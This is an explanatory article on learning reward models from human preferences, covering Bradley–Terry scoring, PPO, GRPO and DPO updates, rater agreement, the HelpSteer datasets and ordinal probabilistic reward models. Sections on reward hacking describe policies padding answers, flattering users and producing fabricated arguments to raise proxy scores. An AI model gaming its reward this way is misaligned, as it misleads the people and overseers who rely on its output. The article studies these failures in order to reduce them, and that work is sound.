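# Learning Reward Proxies from Human Preferences Beyond a Single Score

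## How human choices become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for identifying one. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A computer can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, but it has no such check for whether a letter of condolence is kind or whether a summary has left out what its reader needed. Developers therefore show people several answers, record which ones they choose, fit a model that predicts those choices, and train the language model to write answers that the predictor scores highly.

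The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A reward proxy is any scoring procedure, learned or written by hand, that stands in for human judgement during training. The usual kind is a scalar reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train InstructGPT models on the varied requests that customers were sending to OpenAI. Their raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement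 Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It handles what those two handle badly, mainly style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From prompts to comparisons

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore first teach it to answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts.

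For each of about 33,000 prompts, the OpenAI team sampled between four and nine responses and had a contractor rank them. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four responses to 36 for nine. But comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. The team therefore had to keep all the comparisons from a prompt in the same training step.

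Contractors compare answers instead of writing more of them because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. This holds for both people and AI judges. The drawback is that a choice is relative. If both responses get a date wrong, the rater still picks one, and that response is labeled "chosen" in the data.

Raters also disagree with one another. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, they split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The learned preferences therefore carry over to new raters, but the models still get more than a quarter of individual choices wrong. Collecting more detailed answers doesn't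 necessarily help, because the next step often discards the detail. Some early work had raters mark the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which option they preferred.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers build the reward model by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. To connect two such numbers to one human choice, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings.

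Give every item a positive strength p. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score s, that is, p = exp(s). Substituting, and dividing top and bottom by exp(s(A)), gives

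P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between the scores. To fit the network, developers look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Probabilities of separate choices multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into something to minimise. For one pair in which the rater chose A, the loss is

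loss = −ln σ(s(A) − s(B))

Suppose the network scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The difference is 1.0, exp(−1) is 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training moves the two scores apart in the first case and together in the second, and it moves them more when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

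| Score gap | Probability of choosing the higher-scored response | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The gap between the two scores reflects how reliably people choose A, and is a poor measure of how much better A is. If 73 of 100 raters shown the same pair choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.0, because that gap predicts 73%. When A differs from B only by a corrected typo, nearly everyone will choose A, so the gap that minimizes the loss is large even though the improvement is trivial. When raters split evenly, that gap is zero, even if they feel strongly about their choices.

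### Only differences count

Adding 100 to both scores in the example raises A to 102 and B to 101, but the difference is still 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can be different for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the standard training objective. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

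A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "good". It means something only beside the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Whether that matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. In the simplest use, best-of-N, the developer samples N responses, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. In Lambert's example, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the method returns the one that scored 0.7. Adding the same constant to all four scores would not change which one is highest, so best-of-N is unaffected.

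Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses, which can cause problems if the selection compares scores across prompts. The worked example has five prompts with four responses each. Taking the best response per prompt keeps one from every prompt, but taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt, at 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, whose best is 0.6. Adding 1.0 to all the fifth prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, yet the overall top five then includes all four of that prompt's responses, and the human comparisons don't determine which top five is right.

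### Training the policy on the score

In full RLHF the policy learns from the scores of its own fresh responses. For each prompt x it writes a response y, and training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible on average:

s(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the one it started from. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. If the policy now gives a response 148 times as often as it used to, the logarithm is about 5. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so a score of 2.0 counts as 1.5.

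Rafailov and colleagues write out the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the responses scored 2.0 and 1.0 are the only options and start out equally likely. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the higher-scored response 73% of the time. A small β makes the policy follow the reward model almost completely. With β = 0.1, it gives the higher-scored response about 22,000 times as often as the other.

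The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from responses that the starting policy wrote, and it is reliable only near them. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring replies, but it slows learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent teams have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and describes doing so as a risk where the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge.

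Two algorithms do most of the actual updating. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, makes a response more likely when it beats the reward that a separate network predicted, makes it less likely when it falls short, and limits how far any one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does away with the separate network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of response i in a group of G as

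A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r(1) … r(G)) / standard deviation of r(1) … r(G)

where r(i) is its reward. Responses above the group's mean get a positive advantage and become more likely; those below get a negative one. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule that GRPO shares with PPO, adds a small constant to the denominator so that a group of identical scores does not cause a division by zero.

If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 100 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, which is desirable. But it also means that GRPO reinforces the best of four terrible answers as strongly as the best of four excellent ones, if the gaps between the scores are the same.

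Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the gaps between scores, which was the one thing Bradley–Terry training did determine. If the scores shrink to 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the advantages are still +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so differences that may be pure noise push the policy as hard as real ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the top response in the shrunken group gets an advantage of 0.01, compared with 1.0 for the top response in the original group. Lambert sees a drawback in omitting it, because the division gives more weight to a rare success on a very hard problem, where only one response in the group succeeds.

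Some developers skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to express a response's score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fitted the policy directly to the human choices. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reinforcement learning, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and implicitly gives each response a single score.

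### When the score goes up and the answers do not

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Suppose longer answers won most of the comparisons because they usually contained more of what people wanted, and the reward model learned to add 0.5 for each extra paragraph, whatever it contains. If the policy adds two paragraphs of padding to a correct answer that scores 2.0, the score rises to 3.0 but the reader is worse off. Best-of-N can produce the same result without training the policy, because it picks the highest-scoring response, and one padded response among thirty candidates is enough.

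*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists this kind of padding among the most common forms of reward hacking, along with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The survey defines a proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given response. It describes hacking as a systematic shift in probability during training towards responses that do well on the proxy and badly on the real objective. Early in training, a high score usually goes with a better answer. Later, the policy reaches kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, and researchers can sometimes see the proxy and the true reward diverge.

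Ackermann and colleagues observed one such case. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems and used a Qwen model three times its size as the judge. The true reward collapsed even though the judge had the correct answer to every problem and comparing two final answers would seem to leave little to exploit.

### The compression claim

The score s(x, y) leaves out much of a rater's judgement. It does not measure quality on an absolute scale, and it cannot distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from a pair that splits the raters into two convinced camps. It also combines competing criteria, and their priority cannot be changed once the score is finished. OpenAI's raters, for example, put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The score cannot represent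 a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also doesn't record the reasons for a preference. When OpenAI evaluated its models, it collected quality grades from 1 to 7 and answers to eleven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss cannot use this information.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that this sort of loss is a large part of why hacking happens, an idea they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from a response depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator compresses these into far fewer dimensions, often one, so very different responses end up with the same score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator rates alike. When two responses earn the same reward, optimisation pushes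 the policy towards whichever is easier to produce, which is usually the fabricated argument. Wang and colleagues add that when developers update the evaluator and the policy in turn, the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

If the hypothesis is right, a structured reward proxy, one that produces more than a single number per response before anything is combined, should leave fewer of these ties and be harder to hack. This claim is testable but needs sharpening first, because the survey defines compression so broadly, including limited model capacity, yes-or-no outcome checks and short context windows, that almost any mistake by an evaluator counts. The mathematics judge is an awkward case because a single number is enough to record whether a final answer is correct, and the judge simply got it wrong. Extra structure might help recover information that a score leaves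 out without correcting a mistaken score.

A more basic difficulty is that a proxy that grades accuracy and clarity separately has to merge the two grades before the policy can learn from them. GRPO needs one reward, r(i), for each response, PPO needs a reward, and best-of-N needs at least a ranking. With equal weights, a response graded 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity scores 0.7. A well-written response with muddled facts, graded 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity, also scores 0.7, so the two are tied again. Wang and colleagues observe that in every standard method the target reduces to an evaluator that returns a single real number.

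A defender of separate grades can answer that it matters who combines the criteria, and when. In a scalar reward model, the raters and the network combine them, and the weighting is hidden. With separate grades, the developer chooses the rule, and can give a response a low score for a factual error however well it reads, or weight accuracy more heavily for a medical question than for a wedding toast. Whether this produces better policies is an empirical question. A fair test also needs a single-score reward model that is just as large and trained on as many comparisons, including new human choices between the current policy's responses. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar in 2022, when they drew some of their comparisons from partly trained policies.

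## Collecting choices, grades and written reasons from people

A reward model uses raters' answers to learn what people want, so a developer who wants more than a single score must first decide what to ask raters. The formats used vary a good deal. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, includes examples of thumbs-up buttons, pairs of ChatGPT answers shown side by side to ordinary users, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie.

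### What to ask a rater

Once a rater has read two responses, choosing between them takes one click. The choice records only which response the rater picked, so a rater who can't tell them apart leaves the same label as one who is certain. Asking how much better the winner is takes barely any more effort, because the rater has already compared the two. The answer separates large differences from near-ties, but raters use the scale differently, so one may answer "much better" where another would answer "better" for the same difference.

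An absolute rating grades each response separately, say from 1 to 5. These grades can be compared across prompts, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot. But raters' grades cluster in the middle of the scale and shift with the order in which they see responses, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types. A five-point scale is also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters at NVIDIA's data vendor both grade responses and choose between them. The grades and choices had a correlation of 0.90, yet raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness grades. When the NVIDIA team turned grades into choices by subtracting one from the other, the resulting Bradley–Terry models did comparatively poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)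 cites a similar finding that preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagree significantly, for both human and AI raters.

Grading several qualities takes raters more work, but it shows whether a response lost on accuracy or on clarity. A rater who already has a favourite may let that preference influence every grade.

Raters who can declare a tie don't have to invent a difference, but they can also use ties to avoid hard choices. NVIDIA left out the tie option so that raters would have to choose and would look harder at small differences. As a result, some recorded preferences between nearly equal answers are close to random.

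Written reasons take the most work to collect, since one person has to write them and another has to check them. Of the three kinds of feedback, only written reasons let people point out faults the developer did not think to ask about. They are also the hardest to use in a loss function, and judge models that learn from them need a different kind of training.

Collecting this data at scale is expensive. Lambert says that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out their goals and methods.

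### HelpSteer3, from raters to labels

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected nearly all of these at once. It contains 40,476 pairs of responses written by 17 models. About 46% of the pairs answer general prompts, 22% concern code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% are scientific or technical. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, but 85% of those who rated general prompts were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Raters of technical prompts needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

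Each rater first graded both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for specific faults such as missing information. The rater explained each helpfulness grade in 50 to 250 words. The rater then compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified the comparison in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the web but could not use a language model.

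The guidelines tell raters to prioritise helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. If a prompt asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, raters should prefer a response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong over one that names England but gets both right. A "much better" rating requires a gap of at least two points in helpfulness, so the strength of a preference and the difference between the grades are not independent evidence. Raters who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. Raters also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset doesn't cover these areas, where a bad answer can do real damage.

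Three to five people judged each pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. Under the same rule in the earlier dataset, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. If the three scores spanned two points or less, the team averaged them and rounded to a whole number. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair counts as a tie even though two of the three raters preferred the first response. The team left ties out of reward model training.

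This cleaning explains much of the dataset's high reliability. Weighted kappa measures agreement between raters and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. HelpSteer3 reaches 0.890 after cleaning. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reported 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after removing outliers and widely split pairs, and 0.878 after also removing ties. The data left for training a reward model therefore includes few of the questions on which people really differ.

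The strength labels also vary with who collected them. The general, technical and code ratings from Scale AI cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while the multilingual ratings from the company Translated cluster around zero. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though easier multilingual prompts could also be the cause.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports a test on HelpSteer3 that used simple classifiers to predict the majority's choice for each pair of responses. One rater's plain choice supplied most of the information, and adding the strength of the preference and the written reason helped only modestly. The design favours this result, because the target is also a plain choice and that rater helped decide it. The written reasons carried 0.892 bits of information about the strength of a preference,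 against roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons among raters. But NVIDIA's guidelines told raters to open each reason with a stock sentence stating which response was better and by how much, so some of those bits may come from that sentence.

### How often raters agree

The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, although Ouyang and colleagues had screened only the training raters. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reported 72% agreement among raters, with rates from about 65% to 85% depending on the rater and how similar the two summaries were.

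Later figures are no higher. For the benchmark *HREF* (2024), 16 native English speakers with degrees passed a qualifying test and compared answers to instructions for $16 an hour. They agreed 67.0% of the time overall, and between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the kind of task. Agreement is lower where taste matters more. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An AI judge matched the majority of raters 72.0% of the time. This is higher than the agreement between two people mostly because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's opinion, and so easier to match.

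### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a reward proxy picks the response marked as better. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, each labeled by one rater, and each label has an 80% chance of matching the majority view. A model that always picks the majority's choice scores about 80%. It is marked wrong on the remaining pairs even though most people would agree with its choices. To score higher, it would have to predict when individual raters disagree with the majority.

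Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. A model that gives the majority view on 90% of the pairs scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. That is only six points below the perfect model's 80%, although the model gives the majority view ten points less often.

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of how often a reward model could predict a rater's choice at best. Two raters who each match the majority 80% of the time, independently, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. By the same calculation, the 72.6% agreement on InstructGPT implies a ceiling of about 84% if every pair is equally hard. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is only 72.6%. OpenAI's reward models predicted their own raters' choices 72.4% of the time, so they may have been at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

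The agreement rate among human raters is therefore not a ceiling on model performance. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The best were right about 74% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among human raters. But an older model trained on this kind of label tracked the human judgements more closely, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.50 for the best of the newer models.

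Having more raters judge each pair makes the combined label more reliable. If three raters each match the majority view 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their combined vote matches it 90% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice. In OpenAI's summary data, taking the most common label of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, while independent mistakes would have given about 81%. The researchers' own labels were noisy, and some pairs probably misled several raters at once. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement did not help.

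### Putting strength into the loss

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

One way to use the grades is to demand a larger score gap for a stronger preference. If the rater chose A, the margin loss is

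loss = −ln σ(s(A) − s(B) − m)

where m grows with the grade. Take a pair with a score gap of 1.0. The ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3 it is 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart about three times as hard.

A soft label instead replaces the certain verdict "A won" with a probability p that A is better:

loss = −p ln σ(s(A) − s(B)) − (1 − p) ln σ(s(B) − s(A))

With p = 1 this is the ordinary loss, which for a single pair always falls as the gap widens. With p below 1 there is a best gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), and training pulls the scores back together if they overshoot it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list values that other teams have used:

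| Grade | Margin m | Soft label p | Score gap with the lowest soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried a third option, multiplying the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, which amounts to showing the model the stronger preferences more often. They trained all versions on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, each with a marked winner. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7, so using preference strength improved the score by about a point at best. NVIDIA's own researchers stopped using RewardBench in 2025 because it was nearly saturated and had quirks that revealed the right answer.

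The numbers in the table are guesses, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that they aren't based on any theory of how raters choose a grade. Their method still gives each response a single score, but it learns cut points for the gap between two responses' scores. When the gap falls between two of these cut points, "slightly better" is the most likely grade. When it passes the higher one, "better" becomes most likely, and so on. The model's predicted grade was within one step of the rater's about 85% of the time. On the benchmarks, the method matched or beat the versions with hand-set numbers.

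### What finer grades can prove

Liu and colleagues' theory of soft labels rests on the assumption that, whatever scale raters use, their labels average out to the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If raters can only answer 1 for A or 0 for B, they must answer 1 in 80% of cases. If they can also answer 0.5 for a tie, they could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. Both sets of labels average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06 with ties.

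From this they prove that the scale makes no difference with unlimited data, because the expected loss is the same. With limited data, labels on a finer scale give a Rademacher complexity no higher than two labels do. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The proof covers only this guarantee, so a particular reward model may not perform any better with finer labels.

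Finer labels did raise scores on RewardBench in their experiments. A small Llama model trained on two-way labels scored 76.7%. Adding a tie option raised this to 80.2%, five levels to 81.0%, and the exact probability to 81.9%. A small Gemma model went from 82.4% to 85.8% with a tie option and gained almost nothing from five levels. On test pairs drawn from the training dataset, the differences were within the variation between runs.

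However, a larger reward model, not people, generated these labels, in a way that satisfied the assumption exactly. Human raters who say "slightly better" are usually describing the size of a difference. When the only difference is a corrected typo, nearly all raters would call the corrected response "slightly better", so a soft label of 0.75 would be far too low. Liu and colleagues propose redefining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. That would fit the mathematics, but raters would have to estimate other people's preferences.

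They also tested ties separately, keeping the number of training pairs fixed and varying the share of ties. Accuracy on pairs from the training dataset improved for both models when a quarter or half of the training pairs were ties. On RewardBench the results went up and down without a pattern. When all the training pairs were ties, both models fell to chance or below.

### Biases that raters share

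Averaging removes mistakes that raters make independently, but not the ones they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias a whole pool of raters in the same direction without reducing their agreement.

The order of the responses has a small effect on raters' choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In HelpSteer3, the average preference between the first and second responses was almost exactly zero.

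Length matters more. Chosen responses are on average only slightly longer than rejected ones, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the bias consistent but modest, but training can enlarge it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on HelpSteer3's English data and another on its multilingual data, then tested both on pairs with a known right answer. The English model picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both responses were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The instruction to prefer the shorter of two tied responses evidently did not prevent the English model's large drop.

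People sometimes want the longer answer, so removing the preference for length altogether does not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections, one to the data and one to the reward model, that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

A preference for agreement is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points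 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study differing values.

Much of that preference is harmless, such as the gap of over 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. It is worrying when the response should have challenged the user's claim, and the datasets differ on these cases. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

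*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers two explanations for why raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They may find the agreeable answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake and think the answer is true. Telling raters to put accuracy before kindness addresses only the first case, and raters who share the mistake need to check the facts.

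## Predicting several qualities or a spread of scores

Two modest extensions of the scalar reward model predict more than a single score. One predicts how likely each grade is, and the other predicts a score for each quality, such as correctness or coherence. Both still take one prompt and one response at a time, so a developer can swap them in for an ordinary reward model.

### A probability for each grade

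*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from a team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and other institutions, presents the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, or OPRM. It gives each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9, without adding a layer to the underlying language model. The prompt sets out the criteria, shows the response and ends with "Score:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so OPRM takes the probabilities of the nine digits and rescales them to sum to one. The scale stops at 9 because tokenizers usually split 10 into two tokens, and scoring both would take more computation.

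The training data are ordinary pairs. Imagine drawing a grade for each response at random from its predicted probabilities. The chance that the chosen response gets the higher grade is

P(chosen wins) = sum over all grades i of c(i) × (r(1) + … + r(i − 1))

where c(i) and r(i) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected responses get grade i. The loss is −ln of this chance. Take a scale of only three grades, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the rejected one:

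| | Rejected gets 1 (0.5) | Rejected gets 2 (0.3) | Rejected gets 3 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen gets 1 (0.1) | 0.05, tie | 0.03, loss | 0.02, loss |
| Chosen gets 2 (0.3) | 0.15, win | 0.09, tie | 0.06, loss |
| Chosen gets 3 (0.6) | 0.30, win | 0.18, win | 0.12, tie |

The chosen response wins with probability 0.63, ties with probability 0.26 and loses with probability 0.11. The loss counts only wins, so it is −ln 0.63, or 0.46. If the model were certain that both responses deserved a 2, the chance of a win would be zero and the loss infinite, even if the two really were close. Moving 0.1 of the chosen response's probability from grade 1 to grade 2 raises the chance of a win to 0.68. The Shenzhen team proves that moving probability to a higher grade in this way never lowers the chance of a win, so training keeps pushing chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, much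 as the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap between two scores.

The paper also proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of the same idea. Let the grades be continuous, and suppose the difference between the two responses' grades follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with scale 1 and centre μ = s(A) − s(B). The chance that this difference falls below zero is 1 / (1 + exp(μ)). The chance that A wins is therefore

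1 − 1 / (1 + exp(μ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference has this distribution when every response's grade follows a Gumbel curve, a lopsided bell, of the same width. So Bradley–Terry is compatible with a spread of opinion about each response, as long as the spread is the same for all of them. OPRM lets it vary, though its nine grades can only approximate the continuous version.

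### Labels for good, normal and bad

A comparison between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. To give the grades a fixed meaning, the Shenzhen team had GPT-4o rate each response on several qualities, then used the average to label it good, normal or bad. People checked the mathematics and code and relabelled wrong answers as bad. Good responses should get grades 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3.

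The simplest way to use these labels is to count only wins in which both responses land in their own bands. But when a good response is compared with a bad one, every combination within the bands is a win. A 7 against a 3 then counts as much as a 9 against a 1, so training no longer pushes the two scores apart. The team's remedy, region flooding, enlarges the set of combinations that count until it forms a triangle like the one in the table above. Training then pushes the good response towards the top of its band and the bad one towards the bottom of its band.

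The team trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 130,000 examples. They tested the models on four benchmarks: RewardBench, RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness), and two PPE sets, one of human preferences and one of tasks with checkable answers.

| Model size | Average of four benchmarks | Average with quality labels | PPE checkable tasks | PPE checkable tasks with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
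| 7B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| 14B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| 32B | 74.2 | 73.9 | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| 72B | 73.1 | 73.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 |

The 32B model beats the 72B one, which the paper attributes to the unusual strength of the original Qwen2.5-32B. On the checkable tasks, code accounts for most of the difference. Without quality labels, the 72B model scored 54.1 on code against 66.2 for the 32B, but it scored higher on mathematics and both knowledge tests. At every size, the quality labels raised both PPE scores and lowered the RewardBench score. The team suspects noise in GPT-4o's labels for tasks without checkable answers.

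The 32B model's average is 2.9 points above that of GPT-4o, the best earlier result in the comparison, but the models differ in size and training data. In a fairer test, the team trained the same 32B model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which lowered its results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Models that predict a single score can also do very well on some benchmarks. DeepSeek's 27B Bradley–Terry model scored 68.3 on PPE human preferences, higher than every version of OPRM, but 57.9 on RMB, where the 32B OPRM scored 75.6.

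Another experiment gave a scalar model the same quality labels as OPRM. Six experts labeled role-play conversations, which the team mixed with general data. Without these labels, a 7B Bradley–Terry model scored 66.3 on the role-play test and OPRM scored 68.1. Weighting the Bradley–Terry loss by the distance between the two quality labels raised its score to 67.9. OPRM with the labels scored 70.2, so predicting a distribution added about two points when both models had the same information.

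The labels brought a larger gain in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The labeled model also pushed responses that experts had picked as clearly good towards grades 7 to 9, and clearly bad ones towards 1 to 3, so a developer can set a minimum acceptable score, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow. An ordinary classifier that predicted good, normal or bad from the same data, and averaged its probabilities into a score, also gave an absolute scale without OPRM's loss, but it was worse at ranking, averaging 70.6 on the four benchmarks against 73.9.

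### Two responses with the same average

The Shenzhen team ranks responses by their average grade, calculated from the nine probabilities. Ranking by the most likely grade instead lowered results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses tied.

Suppose every rater gives response A a 2 out of 3, while half give response B a 3 and the other half give it a 1. Both responses average 2. Raters prefer B to A in half of all comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two also gives them equal scores. The predicted probabilities differ, with a variance of 0 for A and 1 for B, but averaging discards that difference. The team suggests that future work subtract a penalty for uncertainty. A penalty of half the variance would lower B's score to 1.5, which seems sensible for medical advice but much less so for comedy.

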